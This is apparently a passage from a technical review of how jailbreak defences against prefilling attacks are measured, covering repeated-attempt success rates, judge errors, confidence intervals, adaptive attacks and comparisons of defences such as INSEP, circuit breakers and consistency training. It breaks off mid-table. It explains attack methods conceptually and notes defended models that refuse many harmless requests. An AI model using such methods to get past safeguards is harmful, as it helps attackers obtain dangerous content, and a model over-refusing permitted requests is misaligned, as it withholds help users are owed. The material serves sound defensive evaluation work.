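Struppek and colleagues used only automated judges to calculate their rates. They read some of the answers themselves and found that the judges had made a few mistakes in both directions, which they considered too few to affect the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because that would have required experts in sensitive fields. They assume that most were correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

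Success rates also don't measure the quality of the answers, so two models with the same rate may give an attacker quite different amounts of help. Another language model compared prefilled answers with answers from models edited to remove refusals. It chose the edited model's answer in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct, but chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B.

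Most of the requests are for general information and need little reasoning. The researchers expect prefilling to work on specialised technical requests too, but they did not test any, and the success rates and the detail of the answers could differ.

They also left the systematic study of prefill length to later work. The 23 kinds of prefill differ mainly in what they express. Unlike the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the test doesn't measure how a model's resistance changes as the prefill gets longer.

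## How to count successes when each request is tried many times

Struppek and colleagues gave each model 115 chances to fail on every request, whereas a test with the standard phrase usually gives it one. A developer whose defence did badly in the larger test could object that any defence will fail if someone tries often enough. The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is

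$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time.

The reply is that a real attacker also retries. Someone who runs an open-weight model can make 115 attempts at little cost and needs only one to work. This reply is weaker for a closed model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider may notice and block a long run of nearly identical requests. The reply also assumes that the attacker can pick out the one useful answer among many useless ones, which may be hard for a non-expert.

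The any-success rate is therefore a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could get, but it is unfair to compare it with a rate from a single attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack, using the best of 392 answers to each request, and 31% for GCG, using a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures can't show which attack is more effective.

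### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose the bookshop tests a new defence by asking its chatbot for each novel's ending three times, once after each of the openings A, B and C. The chatbot always reveals the ending after A and never after B or C. The mean rate is 33%, and the best-single and any-success rates are both 100%. A tester who had used only opening B would have reported 0%.

Two other defences with the same mean rate show how much that figure leaves out:

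| Behaviour of the chatbot | Mean | Best-single | Any-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals every ending after A and none after B or C | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Reveals each ending after exactly one opening, which is A for a third of the novels, B for another third and C for the rest | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Reveals a third of the endings after any opening and never reveals the others | 33% | 33% | 33% |

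The mean rate is the chance that a randomly chosen opening from the ensemble will work on a randomly chosen request. Few attackers would choose openings at random, and the figure depends on which openings the ensemble contains. If the tester added seven useless openings to the test of the first chatbot, the mean would fall from 33% to 10% without any change to the defence. The mean is still useful for comparing two versions of a defence on the same ensemble, and mistakes by the judge distort it much less than they distort the any-success rate.

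The best-single rate fits an attacker who has only one opening, such as a published one, and the any-success rate fits an attacker who tries the whole ensemble.

A developer needs all three rates to work out what to fix. The first chatbot has one weak spot, so training it to recover after opening A might be enough. The same training would protect only a third of the novels for the second chatbot. The third chatbot's failures depend on the novel, not the opening, so the developer should look at which requests its training covers.

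Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found this kind of gap in two families of jailbreak that work on the user's message. The best version of each attack failed on some requests that other versions could get answered. They warn that a developer relying on the headline rate alone may fix the reported version while other versions can still get those requests answered. They recommend reporting how representative the headline rate is of all the versions tested, and how many additional requests the other versions get answered.

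### Matching the number of attempts

A test that tries each jailbreak many times per request should try the unaltered request equally many times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request for each jailbreak but only one for the unaltered request. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 31% of the unaltered requests and to 88% with the best jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times, with the model's randomness set high, they got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. They used a different judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

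Some of those requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with 50 requests from AdvBench, all of which the same Llama model refused when asked once. When the researchers sent each request 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, a language model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out.

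In further tests on two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that making the models more random raised the success rate for the best of 49 attempts, while the rate for one attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost none to a small chance, which is enough when there are 49 attempts. A paper that reports an any-success rate therefore has to give the randomness settings too.

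How much extra attempts raise the success rate also depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. In *SALSA* (2026), an automated attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 5% of requests with one attempt, 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If every request had the same 5% chance per attempt, the formula would predict 54% with 15 attempts, 92% with 50 and 99% with 100. The measured rates are a little lower, as expected if some requests are harder than others. In an extreme case, if half the requests had a 10% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the single-attempt rate would still be 5%, but no number of attempts could raise the any-success rate above 50%.

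Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve of success against the number of attempts instead of a single point. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) tries to predict this curve for up to 1,000 attempts from a few samples, and compares the predictions with 10,000 real attempts at each request. This method suits repeated attempts of the same kind, but the openings in an ensemble are not random draws from one source, so results for the first ten may predict the eleventh poorly.

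Two controls are useful for an ensemble. The FAR.AI control repeats the plain request. The second control repeats the standard phrase the same number of times, to show how much the variety of openings adds. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has a 30% chance of revealing any given ending after the standard phrase. Three attempts with that phrase would reveal 66% of the endings. If three different openings also reveal 66%, the variety has added nothing. If they reveal 80%, it has added 14 points. The second control makes sense only with random sampling, not with the greedy decoding used in *Sockpuppetting*.

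Attempts can also differ in the effort they take. In their work on sampling, Beyer and colleagues compared attacks at a fixed total effort, which an attacker could put into either improving a message or drawing more answers to it. Prefills that a person has already written take almost no effort to prepare, so the number of answers is a fair measure of the total effort. It would be a poor measure for an ensemble that a second language model has to write anew for each request.

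### Judge errors add up

A judge also gets more chances to make a mistake when there are more answers. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, with each mistake independent of the others. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the share of requests that the test will falsely count as successes. Two judges who must agree can reduce it, by an amount that depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

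| Attempts per request | One judge | Two judges with independent errors | Two judges that share half their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 115 | 69% | 1.1% | 44% |

With one judge and 115 attempts per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on more than two-thirds of the requests. Its mean failure rate across attempts would be only 1%, however many attempts the tester made.

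A judge's false flags matter most when a defence is good. If 10 out of 10,000 answers are harmful and the judge flags all 10 plus 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 110 answers, and only one in eleven will be a real failure. If an undefended model gives 5,000 harmful answers out of 10,000, the same judge will add about 50 false flags, too few to change the conclusion. A judge can therefore do well in tests on ordinary models and still be too inaccurate to measure a strong defence.

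*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how judges did on difficult cases. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in several ways and had people label 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text says that 22% were harmless, but it also says that the number of answers fell with each step up a five-point scale of harm, which is possible only if the counts are right.) The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found them only slightly better than chance.

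The title comes from that last result, which applies to answers that one judge had already flagged as successful. It doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers, because the set left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result matters here because flagged answers determine an any-success rate. One of the attacks tried each request up to 10,000 times. In the paper's highlighted example, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

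### Why real errors are not independent

The independence assumption fails in several ways, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring two to agree gives less protection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous about the answers to a request and still disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed near its usual 50% to 60%.

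A judge may also misread the same request every time, for instance by treating any mention of a poison as harmful. Such mistakes inflate the any-success rate less than independent ones, because 115 false flags on one request count as only one false success. With an average error of 1% and 115 attempts, the share of false successes could be as low as 1%, if all the errors fall on the same few requests, or as high as 100%, if every request gets at least one. The 69% figure for independent errors lies between these extremes, and labelled answers are needed to find where a real test falls.

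The error rate can also change from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result for single answers as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other, the measured rate is 46%. The models seem to differ by 14 points although they are equally safe.

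This matters when testing defences because a defence can change how a model writes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two common judges on more than 5 million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% between models. They also cite evidence that a judge wrongly flagged more answers from models with circuit breakers than from ordinary models. A judge's error rate measured before a developer adds a defence may therefore be wrong afterwards.

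### Checking the flagged answers

The most direct remedy is human checking, which is manageable because only the flagged answers need to be read. A test with 179 requests and 115 attempts at each produces 20,585 answers. A judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 206 of them. For a strong defence, one person could read all the flagged answers. A weak defence produces far more, but the reader can stop at the first truly harmful answer to each request, because the any-success rate counts a request as a success after one such answer.

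Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence, and screening flagged answers when a test makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged answers to each request before counting a success. This makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads that request every time. Human checkers also make mistakes and can disagree about what counts as harmful, so a report should include the instructions they followed.

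A control without prefills can reveal some judge errors. If the judge flags harmless answers at random, it will also flag them in the control, and the control's any-success rate will be suspiciously high. However, subtracting the control's rate from the measured rate doesn't correct for the false flags. Suppose false flags alone affect 69% of requests and a prefill really works on 30%. If the two are independent, the measured rate is 78%, and subtracting 69 points gives an estimate of 9% instead of the true 30%.

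A low control rate is more reassuring, but it covers only some of the judges' errors. In the FAR.AI control, the two judges together flagged an answer to one of the 179 plain requests sent to Qwen3-Next Thinking, so they hardly ever mistook its ordinary refusals for harm. Answers after a prefill are harder to judge because they often start to comply and then turn vague or refuse. A tester can find the error rate for these answers only by having people label some of them.

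### Confidence intervals for small sets of requests

A test set is a sample of the harmful requests people might make, so a different sample would give a somewhat different success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 requests, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Papers on defences often use even fewer requests and rarely report an interval.

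The usual formula for the interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of requests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result that justifies the formula for large samples.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down near zero, where a good defence should score. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

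$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The two formulas give these results:

| Harmful answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 requests | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 3 of 100 requests | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 75 of 150 requests | 42% to 58% | 42% to 58% |

A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of more than 3%. With no failures, the upper limit falls below 1% only when the defence is tested on 381 requests or more.

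More attempts per request don't solve this problem. The 20,585 answers in a large ensemble test concern only 179 requests, and answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters are unreliable, and that the standard correction also fails when there are few clusters. For the best-single and any-success rates, *n* is the number of requests, but the mean rate needs a method that accounts for clusters.

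When two conditions use the same requests, the tester can compare them more precisely by looking at the requests on which their results differ. The Wilson interval is about 8 to 14 points for the 10.6-point gain that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis measured on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.2 to 5.4 points for the single request out of 100 that their ensemble added on Qwen3-8B.

The best-single rate has its own upward bias, because the tester picks the best kind of opening after seeing the results. If 23 kinds of opening all had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent, chance alone would make the highest measured rate on 179 requests about 26%. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best kind on one half of the requests and reporting its success rate on the other half.

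### Why a fixed ensemble gives only a lower bound

An attacker can use openings that the tester never thought of. If *F* is the fixed set of openings in the test and *E* is the set of all openings an attacker could use, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(F) \le \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(E)$$

since adding openings cannot lower the rate. An any-success rate of 5% therefore means that the defence fails on at least 5% of the requests in the test, provided that the successes are real. False flags can push the measured rate above the true one, so a tester has to deal with judge errors before calling the result a lower bound.

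Researchers in image classification faced the same problem some years earlier. Attackers make tiny changes to a picture so that a program misidentifies it, and many defences had failed soon after publication. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four different attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each defence. A picture counts as safe only if all four attacks fail, which corresponds to an any-success rate. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that used slightly more computation found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported for every model but one, and AutoAttack found accuracy more than 10% lower than reported for 13 models.

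Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences for image classifiers, has used it this way. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed two figures for each of more than 120 models: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack had produced. The first figure lets readers compare defences under the same attack, and the second falls when someone finds a better one.

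A fixed set of prefills is a weaker test than AutoAttack in one respect, because the prefills don't adapt to the model. AutoAttack uses the model's responses to search for a new change to each picture. Testing with prefills also requires a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful, while a program can check whether the model mislabelled a picture.

In an adaptive test, the tester also studies the particular defence and chooses an attack to suit it. Kim and colleagues describe a defence's success against any one attack as an upper bound on its real strength, which is the same inequality from the defender's side. Besides the models trained never to write "purple", they tested a defence that rewords each incoming message. This defence stopped nearly all attacks in their standard form, but the researchers could break it once they took the rewording into account.

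Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose attacks for each defence and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring program. For a selected group of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

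The study assumed attackers with a lot of computing power and didn't measure how defences respond to different prefills, so its percentages can't be used as estimates for prefill tests. It does show that a near-zero score on a fixed test can be weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers often use known attacks to build a defence, which then does well against similar ones. They also argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

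However, adaptive tests depend on the tester's skill and patience, so two teams may get very different results for the same defence. A fixed ensemble is better for comparing defences or tracking one over time. A developer who claims that a defence resists prefills in general should also let someone study the defence and write new openings for it, and should report those results separately so that the fixed score remains comparable with others.

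### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring before they compare any rates, and Nguyen and colleagues provide a long list of details that others would need to repeat a test. For a defence tested with an ensemble of prefills, the essential items are these:

- The kinds of opening, with the number of wordings of each, their length, and whether they name the request. A description by kind lets readers judge how varied the ensemble is without giving them a working attack.
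- Any overlap with the defence's training, including openings of the same kind or from the same source. Results for held-out prefills belong in a separate column.
- The number of attempts per request, the settings that control randomness, and the results of controls with equally many attempts.
- The mean, best-single and any-success rates, with confidence intervals and the number of requests. Publishing the verdict for each request and opening lets others calculate any further rate they need.
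- The judge's instructions and threshold, and its error rates on answers that people have labelled. These should include answers from the defended model after a prefill.
- The results of any adaptive test, with an account of how much the tester knew about the defence.
- The share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses, compared with the same model before the defence.

A defence could score 0% on all three success rates by refusing everything, so the last item matters as much as the others. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend test sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Each question needs only one answer, so the set can be large. For a defence against prefills, the tester should also start answers to harmless requests with the ensemble's openings. A model that has learned to break off after any agreement might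 refuse to continue "Sure, here is how to bake bread", and the tester would not discover this by sending only harmless requests without prefills.

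## 2026: defences tested against more than one opening

Developers of jailbreak defences usually ran their own prefill tests, each with its own models, requests and openings, so readers could not tell from the published scores which defence worked best. In November 2026, researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase published *INSEP*, which compares seven defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, on the same prefill test. They applied the defences to eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about attackers who edit a model's weights, and prefilling is only one of the five attacks it covers.

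### Seven defences under the same prefills

The test used the two forms of opening that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had tried alongside the standard phrase, one with a changed ending and one written as a heading. The paper's settings list six phrases and five heading formats, for up to 11 wordings.

A classifier (a small language model trained to grade answers) scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and *INSEP* reports the mean score. Unlike an ASR, this mean doesn't show what share of the answers were harmful. A mean of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the answers being fully harmful and the rest harmless, or from all of them being slightly harmful.

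| Defence | Mean harm score after a prefill | Lowest and highest score on any model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.090 to 0.773 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.008 |
| INSEP | 0.036 | 0.002 to 0.231 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.161 | 0.010 to 0.475 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.200 | 0.006 to 0.668 |
| Booster | 0.273 | 0.074 to 0.418 |
| ART | 0.286 | 0.070 to 0.417 |
| ReFAT | 0.503 | 0.149 to 0.682 |

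AMRA, ART and ReFAT have a different main purpose, which is to keep a model refusing after an attacker has removed the internal signal that triggers refusals. Booster is meant to protect a model against further training on harmful examples.

Latent adversarial training had the lowest harm score on all eight models, but it damaged some of them. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.002 but refused about 87% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On Mistral 7B the defence worked as intended, lowering the harm score from 0.773 to 0.008 while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5.5% to 6.1%. The method needs no list of openings, so memorised phrases do not easily explain this result. However, it searches for internal disturbances aimed at particular harmful answers, some of which may begin with an agreement.

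The results for circuit breakers varied much more. On Mistral 7B they lowered the harm score to 0.010, in line with the large drop Zou and colleagues measured in 2024. However, only 62% of the retrained model's answers were well formed, and it refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, far more than in the original tests. On four other models, circuit breakers changed the score by no more than 0.013.

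The training settings may explain some of this. The JPMorgan researchers trained every defence themselves instead of using published models, and mostly kept the default settings, which the developers had often chosen for other models. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each of five defences. One of the three best versions of circuit breakers scored 0.013 after a prefill, compared with 0.098 under the default settings, and refused only slightly more harmless requests. The other two hardly differed from the default version. The 0.013 is probably too favourable, because the search used the prefill score as one of its criteria. Still, it suggests that a retrained defence's poor score can result from its settings.

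ReFAT raised the harm score on seven of the eight models. It has no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description, as they did with ART and AMRA. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* left ReFAT out of its own comparison because the published results could not be reliably reproduced. The score of 0.503 may therefore reflect the reconstruction more than the method.

*INSEP* ranks the researchers' own defence first on a composite score that combines harm under all five attacks with the model's answer quality and general knowledge. The composite sensibly penalises a model that refuses everything, but prefilling accounts for only a fifth of the harm figure, so the ranking does not show which defence resists prefills best. Latent adversarial training ranks first when only prefill harm is counted.

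A mean score does put a limit on what an attacker could gain by trying every opening. If a tester tries each of *n* openings once on each of *N* requests, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score for request *i* after opening *j*, and *m* is the mean of all these scores, then

$$m \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij} \;\le\; \min(1,\, nm)$$

because the highest score for a request cannot exceed the sum of its scores. Suppose the researchers had tried all 11 wordings on every request. The average of the highest scores would then be at most about 0.03 for latent adversarial training, but it could reach 0.40 for INSEP and 1 for circuit breakers. The first of these defences would look strong under any counting rule. For the other two, the mean leaves open how much an attacker would gain from a choice of openings.

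### Training on a pool of 86 openings

INSEP includes training against prefills. Its developers collected 86 acceptance phrases, ranging from formal to terse and including the standard phrase. Some lead into a numbered list, a heading or a block of computer code. At every training step, the program draws one of these openings at random for each harmful request and trains the model to follow it with a refusal. The loss is

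$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefill}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\pi}\left[-\log P_\theta(r_x \mid x, \pi)\right]$$

where π is the opening and *r<sub>x</sub>* is the refusal that the original model gave to request *x*. The idea comes from the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, but they cut off complete harmful answers at different points, whereas this pool contains only short beginnings.

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method missing, which gives an idea of how much the pool contributes:

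| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Mean harm score after a prefill |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.101 |
| INSEP without the pool of openings | 0.062 |
| Complete INSEP | 0.022 |
| INSEP with the pool but without its main loss | 0.010 |

The main loss makes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, which hinders attackers who edit the weights. This loss wasn't needed against prefills, since the version without it scored at least as well as the full method. The low prefill score seems to come mostly from the pool, combined with ordinary training on refusals and helpful answers.

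Adding the same training to ReFAT lowered its score on this model from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still about twice the score of the model with no defence. ART already trains on harmful openings, and it scored 0.302. Training on openings therefore doesn't guarantee a good result if the rest of the training makes the model more likely to continue them. The underlying model also matters, because with the same pool INSEP scored 0.231 on Mistral 7B, about ten times its score on Qwen2.5 7B.

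Another limitation is that the loss averages over the pool, while an attacker can pick the weakest opening. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has learned to refuse with certainty after 85 of the 86 openings, but refuses only 10% of the time after the last one. The average loss is then

$$\frac{85 \times 0 + (-\log 0.1)}{86} \approx 0.027$$

which is the same as if the chatbot refused about 97% of the time after every opening. The training program can't distinguish the two cases from the average loss, but a customer who finds the weak opening will learn the ending of the novel nine times out of ten.

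### How new a held-out prefill is

The two test forms were absent from the pool of 86 openings but are similar to openings in it. The test openings are agreements and headings, and the pool also contains agreements, some of which lead into headings. An appendix of *INSEP* lists a third test form, the plain acceptance phrase, which would overlap with the pool, but the description of the results mentions only the other two.

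A held-out prefill is a harder test if it is a new kind of opening rather than a new wording of a familiar one. If the bookshop trains its chatbot to recover after 86 ways of saying yes, the chatbot will probably also recover after an 87th. That would show that the model has learned more than a list of sentences, but the bookshop still wouldn't know what happens after the first line of a plot summary, which contains no agreement. It needs a new kind of opening like that one to test whether the model has learned to stop whenever an answer is heading towards harm.

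In their "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues saw perfect scores only until they searched for new attack texts. A pool of openings could have the same weakness if its developers write both the training and test sets in one style.

A tester could measure this directly by dividing the openings into kinds, training the defence on all but one, and testing it on the one left out. Repeating this for every kind would show which kinds the model can handle without training on them. With 23 kinds, this would take 23 training runs, which is practical for a method like INSEP that needs only 150 training steps.

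### Consistency training with 23 kinds of opening

In June 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* by Gautam, Shah and colleagues used a much more varied set of openings for training. Following the classification by Struppek and colleagues, they had a language model without safeguards write 23 prefills for each request in ClearHarm. They then tested the trained models on 50 new pairs, each combining an AdvBench request with a prefill.

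Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a manipulated input as it would to the plain one. The original model supplies the target, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. Here the plain input is the request alone, and the manipulated input is the request followed by a prefill.

The version that worked compares outputs. The original model receives the plain request and gives its probabilities for the first token of a reply. For a harmful request, most of that probability goes to words that begin a refusal. Training then pushes the new model towards the same probabilities at successive points along the prefill. For a prefill of *k* tokens, the loss is

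$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\Big\|\;P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{\le j})\Big)$$

where *ŷ*<sub>≤*j*</sub> is the first *j* tokens of the prefill and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that Qi and colleagues used. In the bookshop example, the chatbot would learn to start its usual refusal after "Sure", after "Sure, here" and so on, as though it had not yet written anything. Gautam and colleagues also added a small amount of ordinary refusal training, to stop the model from settling into agreement in both conditions.

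They measured the compliance that the prefill added, which they call the prefill attack rate:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request, prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request})$$

If a chatbot gives away 2 endings out of 50 without a prefill and 28 with one, the rate is 52%. These are the results:

| What the training matched | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 52.0% | 36.0% |
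| Output probabilities | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Internal activations | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Attention patterns | 46.0% | 36.0% |
| Output probabilities and some internal activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two versions that matched only internal states failed because the prefill comes after the request. A language model processes text from left to right, so the numbers it computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Its internal numbers for the request are therefore the same with or without a prefill. A loss that compares them is already zero before training starts, so the model can't learn anything about prefills from it.

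The same methods can work against manipulated messages, because text placed before a request changes the numbers the model computes for that request. A prefill affects only later positions, where the output-matching loss applies. The rise to 80% on Gemma shows that training without a useful signal can be harmful.

### What zero added compliance in 50 pairs can establish

The drop from 52% to 0% is far too large to be due to chance. The requests came from a different collection than those used in training, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than a test on the training requests would be. But 50 pairs are too few to show that failures are rare.

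Take the most favourable reading, in which the trained model complied with none of the 50 requests, with or without a prefill. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 6%. The actual result is slightly weaker because PAR is a difference, so a model that complied with two plain requests and two prefilled ones would also score 0.0%.

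This was also not an any-success test, because each pair gave the model only one opening to resist. If the model had a 5.8% chance of failing after any opening, independently each time, an attacker who tried 23 openings on the same request would succeed about 75% of the time. The true figure may well be zero. Testing 50 requests with all 23 kinds of opening would give much clearer evidence and need only 1,150 answers per model.

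The single figure for each model also combines all the kinds of opening in the 50 pairs, so readers can't tell from it whether the trained models do equally well on all 23 kinds. PAR depends on the choice of pairs. Without added training, Gemma 3 27B had a PAR of 36% on the AdvBench pairs but 52% on prefills for ClearHarm requests.

Gautam and colleagues used the ClearHarm prefills to test whether training against other problems also protects against prefills. Output matching on manipulated user messages lowered Gemma's rate from 52% to 34%. A different version of consistency training, which taught the model not to defer to a user's mistaken opinions, had the same effect. Training on prefills gave near-complete protection, so general practice at ignoring manipulation seems to help only partly.

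Output matching only slightly lowered Llama's score on a standard test of general knowledge, from 59.4% to 58.6%. The test doesn't show whether the model would still continue a harmless answer that someone else had begun.

### Prefills of different lengths

Other researchers varied how far a prefill runs into the answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, for example, tests its defence with five lengths of HarmBench's target strings. The defence is trained without prefills. The training repeatedly finds the internal signal that triggers refusals, blocks it, and teaches the model to refuse by some other route. The model should then have several independent ways to refuse, so that an attack which disables one leaves the others working.

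The average ASR of 21.7% with the defence is not typical of any of the five models. On Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was no higher than 5.5% at any length, while on Llama 3 8B it stayed above 80%. Without Llama 3 8B, the average would be about 6%.

The defence had worked best on Llama 3 in the paper's main tests, where six attacks that manipulate the user's message had an average ASR of 0.5%, the lowest of the five defended models. A defence's success against such attacks is therefore weak evidence that it resists prefilling, even if it changes how a model refuses in general. The researchers conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefills. They compared their defence with recovery examples and latent adversarial training in the main tests, but not under prefilling.

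*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used a much wider range of prefill lengths, comparing a short fixed prefill with one of 500 tokens, long enough to contain a substantial part of an answer. Its defence works at run time, as a filter does, and leaves the weights unchanged.

J-Anchor builds on what Yang and colleagues observed inside a model during a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal numbers into the words they make more likely. They tracked a refusal signal, linked to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harm signal, linked to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened during the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with a harmless request, but the harm signal was still detectable.

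The defence therefore tries to keep the refusal signal from fading:

1. Just before the answer begins, it measures the refusal signal *R*<sub>0</sub> and the harm signal *H*<sub>0</sub>. Both are expressed relative to their usual level for harmless requests.
2. If neither signal is clearly raised, it leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise, it measures the refusal signal *R<sub>t</sub>* again at each token of the prefill and of the model's own continuation, and adds back what is missing.

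Leaving out some details, the size of the correction at token *t* is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; \rho \cdot \max(R_0, H_0) - R_t\big)$$

where ρ is a strength setting of 2 or 3, depending on the model. During the model's own continuation, the correction applies only if the refusal signal has dropped below its starting level. J-Anchor can affect prefilled answers, unlike consistency training on internal states, because it acts on the tokens of the answer and not on those of the request.

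Yang and colleagues compared it with AlphaSteer, which also adjusts internal signals, and with two versions of Any-Depth Alignment, a defence designed for long prefills. Any-Depth Alignment inserts the marker that opens the model's turn again partway through an answer, which prompts the model to reassess whether the request is safe. One version, ADA-RK, needs no training on labelled examples, while ADA-LP does. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, with three sets of harmful requests and two of harmless ones:

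| Defence | ASR, short prefill | ASR, 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
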